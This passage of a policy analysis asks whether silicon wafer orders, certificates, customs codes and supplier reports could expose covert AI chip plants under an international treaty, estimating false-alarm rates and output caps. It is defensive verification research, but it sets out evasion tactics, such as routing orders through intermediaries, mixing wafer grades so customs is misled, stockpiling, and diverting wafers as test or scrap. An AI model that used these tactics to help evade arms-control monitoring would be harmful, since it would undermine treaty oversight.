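| Customs declaration | Customs authorities | Tariff code, weight, value, importer |
| Industry statistics | Everyone | Total area and revenue |

### Specifications and certificates

Only the purchase specification contains the full wafer grade. The fab fills in SEMI's form for polished or epitaxial wafers and adds its own limits. Once both sides agree, the supplier normally gives the specification a part number, and later orders quote only that number. An inspector who could read the orders but not the specifications might learn only that a fab had bought 10,000 wafers with a certain eight-character part number.

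300mm wafers travel in sealed boxes of 25, and the supplier sends a certificate of measured results with each lot. For some purposes the certificate is better evidence than the specification, because it describes the wafers the fab received, which may be flatter or cleaner than the ones it ordered. The certificate leaves out any property the fab didn't ask about. The supplier tests a few properties only on sample wafers, because the tests can destroy the wafer. Counting oxygen precipitates, for example, usually means splitting it.

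Two honest suppliers can certify different roughness values for the same surface because laboratories' measurements disagree. SEMI is running a comparison in which seven laboratories measure the roughness of the same 21 wafers. By its October 2025 meeting, the laboratories' results for a single wafer differed in some cases by 50 picometres or more, while a good wafer's roughness is on the order of 100 picometres. The organizers suspected calibration errors, instrument noise or both. At the same meeting, the draft guide to measuring precipitates with a laser failed its vote and went back for rework.

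None of these documents is useful if the supplier is helping to hide the production. A government with a domestic wafer maker can have it leave a customer out of its books.

### Contracts, invoices and stockpiles

Large chip makers buy most of their wafers under multi-year contracts. SUMCO's chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, said on the company's 2025 results call, transcribed by Stock Alarm, that these contracts set only a total volume and did not divide it between legacy and leading-edge wafers "because no one knew" what the split would be. A monitor who obtained the contracts would therefore not learn the wafer grade from them.

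Orders also differ from consumption. In Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Hashimoto describes customers who kept buying wafers they did not need in order to honour their contracts, and who rented warehouses to store them. Most of the surplus was for logic at processes such as 28nm and 40nm. By the second quarter of 2026, some customers were adding to their stocks because they worried about supply, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). A fab's purchases in a given quarter are therefore a poor measure of that quarter's output. A covert plant could also run for a long time on wafers that a declared fab had bought and stored.

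The invoice gives the part number, the quantity and the price. It may also label the wafers "prime", meaning suitable for products, or "test", but buyers don't have to use them that way. Hashimoto claimed that Chinese chip makers use wafers regardless of yield because their government tells them to. He had a motive to say this, since he was talking about his competitors' customers. If he is right, the label "prime" on an invoice is less informative in China than elsewhere.

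An auditor might try to match a supplier's sales against its export declarations. SUMCO records a sale when the wafers arrive, and Hashimoto said that delays at sea can easily move 1–2 billion yen of sales in either direction. At roughly 15,000 yen per wafer, that is about 70,000 to 130,000 wafers, compared with the 3,400 or so logic wafers that the plant in the earlier example needs to make 100,000 working accelerator dies a year.

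### One tariff line for all doped wafers

Customs authorities worldwide classify goods with the Harmonized System, a common list of six-digit codes. Doped silicon wafers fall under 3818.00, which covers chemical elements doped for use in electronics, in the form of discs, wafers or similar shapes, along with doped compounds. Under the official explanatory notes, a wafer stays in this heading even if it has been polished or given a uniform epitaxial layer. It leaves only when further work, such as diffusing dopants into selected areas, makes it a semiconductor device. The code therefore does not distinguish epitaxial wafers for logic from polished ones for memory, and it also covers wafers for solar panels.

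Countries can add their own digits to customs codes. The European Union only separates doped silicon from other doped materials. China has divided single-crystal silicon wafers by diameter, with a boundary at 15.24cm (six inches), so 200mm and 300mm wafers both fall above it. The United States has a single duty line, 3818.00.00, with statistical suffixes that identify materials such as gallium arsenide. Japan, Korea and Taiwan also appear to divide the heading mainly by material. None of these schedules appears to record flatness, defects, oxygen content or the presence of an epitaxial layer, so an inspector could at best learn a wafer's diameter range from the code. Governments revise their schedules often, and parties to a treaty could agree to add a line.

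The declaration also gives the weight and the value, and the value per kilogram easily distinguishes solar wafers from chip wafers, but not one chip-wafer diameter from another. A solar wafer weighs about 10g and sells for perhaps 20 cents, or $20 per kilogram. At the industry's average revenue of 88 cents per square inch, a 300mm wafer of 128g is worth about $750 per kilogram and a 200mm wafer of 53g about $810.

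Price per kilogram could in principle distinguish epitaxial wafers from polished ones. Lion Microelectronics' average prices are $117 for an epitaxial wafer and $49 for a polished one, or about $910 and $380 per kilogram. But one box of epitaxial wafers shipped with three boxes of $30 test wafers averages $52 a wafer, which looks like a shipment of ordinary polished wafers. A buyer could therefore mislead customs simply by ordering its test wafers from the same supplier.

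The importer's name is probably the most useful entry on the form. If the fab buys its wafers through a distributor or a company that grows epitaxial layers, though, the form lists that intermediary instead of the fab.

### Wafers and export control lists

Goods on an export control list need a licence, and the application can give a government detailed technical information about them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, does not list ordinary silicon wafers, whether polished or epitaxial. The nearest entry, 3.C.1, covers "hetero-epitaxial" materials, which have several layers of silicon, germanium, silicon carbide or certain compounds of gallium and indium stacked on a substrate. A standard epitaxial wafer is not covered because it has only one silicon layer on silicon. The entry could apply to a wafer supplied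 with a silicon-germanium film buried under a silicon cap, which some backside-power methods might need.

The American and Japanese lists follow the same entry. Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its controls in 2023, including machines for growing silicon and silicon-germanium layers, but it added no blank wafers.

US officials restrict wafer sales to some advanced fabs based on what the fabs make. Exporters need a licence to send any item subject to US rules, however ordinary, if they know that a plant in China will use it to make advanced chips. The rules cover plants that make logic chips at 16/14nm or below or with non-planar transistors, or memory chips beyond certain densities or layer counts. Because these thresholds describe chips, a wafer exporter has to find out what the customer makes. The rule misses most of the trade because the largest wafer makers are outside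 the United States, and the wafers they make abroad are mostly not subject to it.

Ordinary silicon wafers have no export-control threshold that points to their intended use, but isotopically enriched silicon does. In September 2024, the United States began to control silicon in which isotopes other than silicon-28 and silicon-30 make up less than 0.08%. Natural silicon contains about 4.7% silicon-29, whose nuclear spin disturbs the quantum bits in some designs of quantum computer. No phone or car chip needs the enriched material, so a laboratory's order for a wafer with such a layer strongly suggests work on quantum computing. Control lists also cover photoresists by the wavelength they suit, and a resist optimized for 13.5nm light is of little use without an EUV scanner.

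### What SEMI and SUMCO publish

The public shipment total is even less detailed than the customs data. SEMI (2026) reports shipments of 3,756 million square inches for the third quarter of 2026, up 13.4% from a year earlier, but its announcement doesn't break them down by diameter or grade. The accompanying comments mention AI demand spreading to power devices and photonics, and bonding and advanced packaging supporting sales of 300mm polished wafers. The covert plant needs 3,400 logic wafers a year, or about 93,000 square inches a quarter, which is about 1/40,000 of the total.

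SUMCO's category of "leading-edge" wafers sounds more promising. In November 2025, an analyst asked Hashimoto how much of the company's 300mm revenue was related to AI. He answered by adding up demand across the whole market, with roughly 500,000 wafers a month for logic at 5nm and below and 200,000–250,000 for HBM. He gave the total as 600,000–700,000, slightly less than the sum of those figures, and said it probably accounted for around 20% of SUMCO's 300mm revenue because the company has a high share in logic and the prices are high.

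The category combines epitaxial wafers for logic with polished wafers for one kind of memory. It excludes ordinary DRAM and NAND flash, although Hashimoto said that NAND made by bonding two wafers needs relatively advanced ones. Alpha Spread's automatic summary of the call overstates what he said by listing the 20% as SUMCO's "AI-related" share. Logic at 5nm and below also includes phone and laptop processors, so AI accounts for only part of it.

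The boundary of the leading edge has also moved. GuruFocus' *Q3 2024 Sumco Corp Earnings Presentation Transcript* defines it as logic at 7nm or finer and lists HBM wafers alongside it. In SUMCO's second-quarter 2025 call, the fast-growing group is again logic at 7nm or below, together with HBM. Hashimoto used 5nm for his estimate that November, but returned to 7nm for SUMCO's new capacity in the next results call. A monitor tracking the published share over several years could mistake a change of definition for a change in production.

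SUMCO's annual securities report, filed in March 2026, is less specific than its chairman's statements. It treats the whole business as a single segment. Its discussion of strategy refers to leading-edge products without naming a process generation, and mentions strong demand from advanced logic and DRAM for AI data centres, with NAND for server drives also expected to grow. No 2026 figure for the leading-edge share appears to be public. Quartr's summary of the second-quarter results reports record 300mm shipments but gives no share.

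Subsidy records show capacity plant by plant. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026) approved up to 19.3 billion yen for SUMCO to convert existing lines to "high-precision" 300mm wafers. Its summary lists 125,000 wafers a month at one plant in Imari and 94,000 at another, both from March 2031. Together these would equal about a third of the leading-edge demand that Hashimoto estimated for 2025. The summary does not define "high-precision" with a flatness or defect value, though the ministry may have one in its files. According to TrendForce's *SUMCO Delays Construction of Two Silicon Wafer Fabs Amid Market Shift* (2026), SUMCO chose upgrades over new plants partly because it expects stricter quality requirements beyond the 2nm generation.

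Hashimoto also said that only two companies, apparently meaning wafer makers, work at the leading edge. He probably exaggerated, since Siltronic and GlobalWafers also offer wafers for advanced chips. But only a handful of companies hold the detailed records for these grades, and a monitor would learn far more from those records than from everything the companies publish.

### Why a purity threshold works for graphite

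Nuclear inspectors can identify reactor-grade graphite in large part by checking it against a threshold. Some reactors run on natural uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only if a surrounding material, the moderator, slows the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite can do this if it contains very little boron. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate exports of nuclear goods, lists graphite with a purity better than 5 parts per million boron equivalent and a density above 1.50 g/cm³, for use in a nuclear reactor and in quantities above 1 kg.

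Boron equivalent converts every impurity into the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons:

BE = Σ C × (σ × A_B) / (σ_B × A)

C is the concentration of each impurity by weight, σ is its capture cross section (how readily its nuclei absorb slow neutrons) and A is its atomic mass. σ_B and A_B are the values for boron. The factor multiplying C is about 4.4 for gadolinium and 0.0006 for iron. Graphite with 3 parts per million of boron and 0.5 of gadolinium has a boron equivalent of 3 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 5.2, so it exceeds the threshold, though its boron alone would not. A hundred parts per million of iron would add only 0.06.

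The limit follows from the physics of the reactor. A carbon nucleus has a cross section of about 0.0035 barns, the unit physicists use. Boron's is about 767, so 5 parts per million adds

5 × 10⁻⁶ × (12.0 / 10.8) × 767 ≈ 0.0043 barns per carbon atom

Graphite at the limit therefore absorbs more than twice as many neutrons as pure carbon. A natural-uranium reactor has so little margin that a builder can't compensate for much worse graphite by using more of it. But a chip plant using wafers with fifty times the allowed defect density can make the same number of chips by processing 64% more wafers.

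Even the graphite threshold isn't enough to identify a reactor, because furnace makers use graphite purified to similar levels, including for the heaters around the crucibles in which silicon crystals grow. The list therefore adds the condition about use. Quantity settles many of the remaining cases, since a graphite-moderated reactor takes hundreds of tonnes and a furnace part weighs kilograms. By contrast, a year's supply of logic wafers for the covert plant would weigh only about 435kg and fit in 136 boxes.

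A wafer property could identify AI chip production, as boron equivalent identifies reactor-grade graphite, only if accelerator dies failed without it and other chips did not need it. Accelerator dies need a pit-free surface, but makers of ordinary memory buy pit-free wafers too. An accelerator and a phone processor made on the same line differ in their mask patterns, which the wafer maker has no part in.

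### Measuring sample wafers at a factory

An inspector allowed to take blank wafers from a fab's storeroom would start with the laser code on each one, which can be traced to the supplier and, if the supplier cooperates, to the certificate. A wafer without a code would need an explanation, though reclaiming could have removed the code.

Measurements can check the certificate or replace it.

| Property | How the inspector could measure it | Difficulty |
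|---|---|---|
| Diameter, thickness | Ruler, gauge | None |
| Oxygen | Infrared absorption | Fails on heavily doped wafers |
| p/p+ epitaxial layer | Infrared reflection | Gives the thickness too |
| p/p− epitaxial layer | Oxygen measured at increasing depths | Usually destroys the sample |
| Site flatness, nanotopography | Specialized optical instruments | Few laboratories outside the industry have them |
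| Surface particles | Laser scanner | Any handling outside a cleanroom adds particles |
| Precipitates | Heating, splitting and etching | Destroys the sample |

Laboratories can also measure the doping of an epitaxial layer from the electrical capacitance of a metal contact on the surface. They have traditionally used a drop of mercury as the contact, but SEMI's members are writing methods that avoid mercury.

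A storeroom also holds test wafers and carriers, which may not match the wafers used in products, so it would make sense to take wafers from the boxes waiting at the start of the production line. Even if those wafers had an SFQR of 12nm, the manager of a declared 28nm fab could say, perhaps truthfully, that the supplier had sent its standard product.

An inspector could learn much more from a single processed wafer. The dies can be measured with a ruler, and a die near 800mm² is too large for a phone chip or most laptop processors. An electron microscope image of a cut edge shows how closely the transistor gates repeat, which is around 51nm for the 5nm generation, whatever the company calls the process. Copper-filled holes through thinned DRAM dies point to stacked memory such as HBM. Most fabs break or scrap some wafers, so an inspector negotiating for access would do better to ask to see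 the scrap bin than the storeroom.

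## Whether wafer orders could single out undeclared accelerator production

Inspectors can check a factory's scrap only if they know where the factory is. Finding an unknown factory requires evidence from elsewhere, such as its purchases. Several proposals for verifying AI agreements mention a chip plant's purchases of materials, but none appears to use wafer grade.

### Proposals to watch chip materials

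The most direct suggestion that supplier sales could reveal secret AI chip production is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker writes that a state could make chips secretly by understating the output of declared machines, installing undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or building an undeclared fab. To catch an undeclared fab, monitors would look for construction with satellites and other intelligence tools, call challenge inspections (visits at short notice to suspect sites), and watch fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of materials or machines. The appendix does not name wafers or any other particular material. Baker wrote it to show that verification could rely mainly on methods with nuclear precedents, and says it is not a policy suggestion.

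One precedent is the procurement channel in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran had to notify the UN Security Council and get its approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports and other dealings abroad. With a similar channel for wafers, monitors would have much less need to guess what a buyer was making, because any purchase outside the channel would be a breach regardless. But a channel for foreign trade would not cover wafers that a state buys from its own manufacturers.

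Baker's history of secret nuclear sites is less encouraging about finding factories through routine records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Its ordinary procedures were not the main source in any of the four cases. But intelligence agencies can also monitor supply chains, so purchase records may have contributed to some of the tips.

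Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate tracking materials and components, from raw materials to EUV machines, as moderately feasible within one to three years. They doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They also write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that regulations and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. One reason they give is that only hundreds or thousands of people have the necessary expertise. Their judgement is plausible for a state that starts from nothing, but a state that already has wafer makers, scanners and advanced fabs would only have to hide one more plant, or part of one.

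The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article VI would have an international agency monitor "key inputs to chip production", but doesn't define them. The agency would start tracking chips at fabrication, after the blank wafer has reached the fab. The draft's list of controlled equipment covers lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and packaging, but no consumable materials. Its sales restrictions apply to advanced chips and the machines that make them, so a supplier could sell blank wafers to anyone, including states outside the treaty. The draft's missing annexes could change this.

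A fuller version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) names EUV machines as a key input and suggests starting with the production of HBM and logic dies, followed by packaging, testing and server assembly. The agreement would also let its governing council limit the number of AI chips produced each year.

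According to the website's notes on Article VI, the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says monitors could still recognize AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Neither feature exists yet when the fab orders its wafers.

### Wafers for 100,000 accelerators

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator introduced in 2022, has a single logic die of 814mm². About 63 whole dies of this size fit on a 300mm wafer, by the formula used earlier. If 60% of them work, each wafer yields 38 good dies, and 100,000 accelerators need about 2,600 logic wafers. The earlier figure of 3,400 wafers was based on 45% of dies working.

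The world shipments that SEMI reported for 2025 equal about 118 million 300mm wafers by area, and the plant would use one in 45,000 of them. Leading-edge logic alone, at about a million wafers a month, is a fairer comparison, but the plant would still use only one in 4,600 of those wafers. Even if only one die in eleven or twelve worked, as in a poor 7nm process without EUV, the plant would need about 18,000 wafers a year, or one in 670 of the leading-edge total.

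The memory takes more wafers than the logic. An H100 has five working HBM stacks of eight DRAM dies each. At an assumed 110mm² per die, about 579 dies fit on a wafer. If 70% of them survive manufacturing and stacking, 100,000 accelerators need 4 million good dies, which takes about 9,900 wafers.

Nvidia announced that its 2026 accelerator, Rubin, would have two logic dies near the scanner's field limit and eight stacks of HBM4. It does not appear to have published exact die areas, so the table uses assumed areas of 800mm² per logic die and 120mm² per DRAM die, with twelve DRAM dies in each stack and the same yields.

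| For 100,000 accelerators | H100 | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies in each | 1 × 814mm² | 2 × 800mm² |
| Logic wafers | 2,600 | 5,100 |
| DRAM dies in each | 40 | 96 |
| DRAM wafers | 9,900 | 26,000 |
| DRAM wafers per logic wafer | 3.8 | 5.1 |

A 2026 accelerator does several times as much computing as an H100, so a plant with a fixed computing target would make fewer accelerators.

The DRAM wafers are no easier to find than the logic wafers, because the plant buys almost four times as many of them but they are mixed in with almost four times as many others. If memory takes 45% of all 300mm wafers, memory makers use about 43 million a year, and the 9,900 for the H100 example would be one in 4,400.

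Base dies and interposers would add roughly 1,200 and 3,300 wafers, for a total of about 17,000. Only the 2,600 logic wafers, or 15% of the total, would normally be epitaxial, so a monitor who watches only epitaxial orders would miss the other 85%.

Far fewer than 100,000 accelerators could matter. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would require states to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. A single logic wafer yields more than twice that many chips. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which they estimate would take 16 H100s two years. One box of 25 logic wafers yields about 950 chips, which could perform that many operations in about 12 days if the work divided perfectly among them. Their memory would take another 94 wafers, or four boxes. No state would build a factory to process five boxes of wafers, but a declared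 factory could divert that many.

### Updating on an order with Bayes' rule

The earlier calculation with 100 fabs, in which an order multiplied the odds by the ratio of two ordering rates, was an application of Bayes' rule. For two possible types of buyer, A and B,

P(A | order) / P(B | order) = [P(order | A) / P(order | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The fraction in square brackets is called the likelihood ratio.

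The table applies this to an order for 300mm wafers with a thin epitaxial layer on a lightly doped substrate. The numbers are invented but roughly follow the pattern of wafer types described earlier.

| Type of fab | Number | Share that place such an order | Fabs ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Memory, 300mm | 50 | 4% | 2 |
| Other 300mm (older logic, sensors, power) | 110 | 30% | 33 |
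| 200mm and smaller | 220 | 0% | 0 |

A fab picked at random has a 20 in 400 chance, or 5%, of making leading-edge logic. The order raises that to 19 in 54, or 35%. It is strong evidence against memory, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.04 ≈ 24, and it rules out 200mm production. Other 300mm fabs are the main source of false alarms, because the ratio against them is only about 3 and they outnumber the leading-edge fabs.

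If the order also sets a very small particle threshold and tight flatness limits, perhaps only 5% of the other 300mm fabs, or five or six of them, would place it. The chance that the buyer makes leading-edge logic then rises to about 72%.

### Singling out accelerators

Suppose that eight of the 20 leading-edge logic fabs make accelerator dies and the other 12 make only processors for phones, laptops and servers. Both groups can use the same epitaxial wafers, so the specification barely distinguishes them (the likelihood ratio is about 1). The chance that the buyer makes accelerator dies is 14% given the basic order and 29% given the more detailed one. Even a specification that ruled out every other kind of fab would raise the chance only to 40%, the share of leading-edge logic fabs that make accelerators.

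A plant making only accelerators might order cleaner wafers, but this would barely help identify it. If 60% of accelerator fabs and 50% of other fabs ordered wafers with a stricter defect limit, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and such an order would raise the chance that a fab was an accelerator fab from 40% to 44%.

Most alarms would therefore be false. With the basic order, 46 of the 54 fabs flagged would not be making accelerators. The method would also miss every fab that makes only HBM, and logic fabs that buy lower-grade wafers or have another company add the epitaxial layer.

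A finished die, a mask pattern, or a shipment of HBM to the plant could settle the question, but an inspector who had any of these would hardly need the wafer order.

### Flagging a buyer with no declared advanced factory

Wafer orders can raise a useful alarm without revealing which chips the buyer makes. A monitor could ask why a company with no declared advanced factory regularly buys wafers suited to one. Phone-chip makers with declared plants would not cause false alarms, because the monitor would expect their orders.

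Buyers other than a covert plant would also order top-grade wafers. Distributors resell them, toolmakers test equipment on them, and research centres such as imec in Belgium run small lines with advanced processes. A fab making older chips may receive a better grade than it needs because that is what its supplier makes. Quantity would not distinguish these buyers from a covert plant, because a plant using 2,600 logic wafers a year would buy about 220 a month, roughly as many as a research line might.

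Suppose 200 buyers of 300mm wafers have no declared advanced factory, but one of them secretly operates such a factory. Each legitimate buyer has a 5% chance of placing a suspicious order. The covert buyer has a 50% chance, since it may avoid suspicion by using stored wafers, a lower grade or an intermediary. The monitor should then expect about ten false alarms and have a 50% chance of flagging the covert buyer. A flagged buyer would have about a 5% chance of being the covert one.

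That 5% assumes the covert plant exists. If the monitor thinks there is only a one in ten chance that it does, a flagged buyer has about a 0.5% chance of being the covert producer. An alarm is then a reason to ask questions, and the draft treaty on the website sets out a simple way to ask them. A state that receives a formal concern must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the agency's executive council can approve a challenge inspection by majority vote, and the state must grant access within 24 hours. Each state can receive at most 20 such inspections a year. Ten false alarms spread over several states would fit easily within that limit, but two hundred would not, so monitors would have to keep the false-alarm rate low.

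A second piece of evidence could raise the probability considerably if it is independent of the wafer order. Suppose satellite images show a large new cleanroom at the buyer's site, and a covert plant is 20 times as likely as an innocent buyer to have one. Assuming the covert plant exists and the two signals are independent, the odds that this buyer is the covert plant rise from about 1:20 to 1:1. But a company building a legitimate 28nm fab would also order good wafers and build a cleanroom, so a cleanroom is much weaker evidence among buyers that have already triggered an alarm. With a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 20, the probability is only 13%. The monitor would do better with evidence that a 28nm fab wouldn't produce, such as a supply of HBM or a report from someone who works at the site.

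Misses are the bigger weakness. Suppose a monitor starts with a 10% belief that a covert plant exists, investigates every alarm and finds nothing. If the plant had a 50% chance of triggering an alarm, the belief should fall to about 5%. If it had only a 5% chance, because the state has its own wafer makers and controls their records, the belief should fall only to 9.5%, so the monitor would have learned almost nothing.

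### Capping a state's possible output

Wafer purchases can also limit how many accelerators a state could be making, without revealing whether it makes any. If W production wafers reach a state in a year, each yields g good logic dies, and an accelerator needs n of them, the state can make at most

W × g / n

accelerators from that year's supply. The cap has to count polished wafers as well as epitaxial ones, since a buyer can add the layer later.

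For many states the cap would be close to zero, because they import very few 300mm wafers and have no domestic producers. This would provide reassurance at almost no cost, but these states are also the least able to build an advanced plant.

Wafer orders put only a very loose cap on undeclared accelerator production in a state with a chip industry. A modest fab that uses 10,000 300mm wafers a month gets 120,000 a year, enough for about 4.6 million dies the size of the H100's. The monitor would have to subtract the wafers that went into declared products, so the result would depend on how accurately the fab accounted for them. If the fab could document 98% of its wafers, the remaining 2,400 would be enough for about 91,000 accelerators. Fabs scrap wafers and use many more for tests, so a 2% gap would not be surprising.

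Monitors would face the same problem when looking for secret production inside a declared fab. A plant that processes 600,000 wafers a year could divert 2,600 of them, about 0.4%, by mislabelling them as test wafers or scrap. The inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe include inventory audits, which would help if the auditors could see broken wafers and match their laser codes to deliveries. The fab would also have to keep its scrap, which it might otherwise sell to a reclaimer.

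Equipment also limits output. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. True output cannot exceed the lower of the wafer and equipment caps. But one scanner can support a lot of production. If a 7nm process without EUV takes 35 immersion exposures per wafer, 2,600 wafers need 91,000 exposures. A scanner rated at 280 wafers an hour and running at 60% of that speed would finish them in about three weeks. In a year, it could expose enough wafers for about 1.6 million accelerators.

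A cap produces a false alarm when it exceeds the agreed limit even though the state makes only permitted chips, and this would be the normal result for any large chip-making state. A cap can also be too low if wafers come from old stocks, smuggling or unrecorded domestic production. To correct for this, a monitor would need stock counts from before the agreement began, audited domestic sales and yield data, which fabs guard closely.

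Scher and colleagues want production limits so that a state can't build up spare capacity, withdraw from the agreement and race ahead. Limiting wafers instead of finished accelerators would also restrict the production of phones and cars. Limiting stocks of blank wafers would be much less disruptive. A state that withdrew would then have a few months' supply and would depend on suppliers that could stop selling to it.

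### The case for watching wafer orders

A plant buys most of its equipment once, and some may have arrived years before an agreement took effect, but the plant uses wafers every day. A covert plant equipped with old scanners would make no new equipment purchases to detect, but it would need silicon for as long as it ran. Few other inputs leave such a continuing trace, and nothing else can replace silicon in an accelerator.

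A monitor could work from the records of a handful of wafer makers without entering a fab or seeing a chip design, which makes the method less intrusive than inspections. MIRI's informal *Summary* of its verification research similarly argues that the chip supply chain is easier to secure than data centres because it has so many bottlenecks.

A covert buyer that tries to stay out of the records also has to involve more people who could talk. It might, for example, route its orders through a distributor, have another company add the epitaxial layer and bribe a storekeeper at a declared fab. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of a violator's accomplices. Wafer monitoring could therefore help even if it never produced a correct alarm.

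### The case against

The likelihood ratios above describe buyers who don't know that anyone is watching. A covert buyer who knows will avoid the suspicious grade. If it orders top-grade wafers openly only 3% of the time and innocent buyers do so 5% of the time, an order for them becomes slight evidence of innocence. Avoiding that grade would raise the plant's wafer needs by only about 9%, even if the substitute wafers had ten times the usual defects.

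Wafers are also cheap to stockpile. Five years' supply for the H100 example is about 13,000 logic wafers, which would fill 520 boxes and cost around $1.5 million at the average price Lion Microelectronics charged for epitaxial wafers. Suppliers usually guarantee a wafer's surface for only about a year, but the plant could clean the wafers again before use. A state that began buying before an agreement came into force would not need to conceal those purchases.

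Tracking wafer orders is weakest in states where a covert plant is most plausible. A state needs an existing chip industry to build one without foreign help, and states with chip industries are more likely to have their own wafer makers. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacturing as the way to evade customs monitoring of chips. Locally made wafers would evade it too, and China increasingly makes its own.

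Monitors would probably get better evidence from other inputs than from wafers. Nearly all HBM goes into accelerators and similar processors, and three companies make most of it, so monitors would learn far more from an unexplained HBM purchase than from an unexplained wafer purchase. An order for EUV resist would likewise point to one of the few plants with an EUV scanner. A monitoring agency with a limited budget and little goodwill from industry should ask for HBM and scanner records before wafer specifications. The remaining argument for wafers is that a state could make its own HBM, give its accelerators ordinary memory or avoid EUV, but would still need silicon.

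Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade a verification system and another tries to catch it. Wafer suppliers could run a simple version with a past year's order books. They would remove the customers' names, ask analysts to pick out the leading-edge plants, and then check the answers. This would replace the invented 5% false-alarm rate with a measured one. The exercise could not measure how often a covert plant would escape detection, because the honest customers had no reason to hide what they bought.
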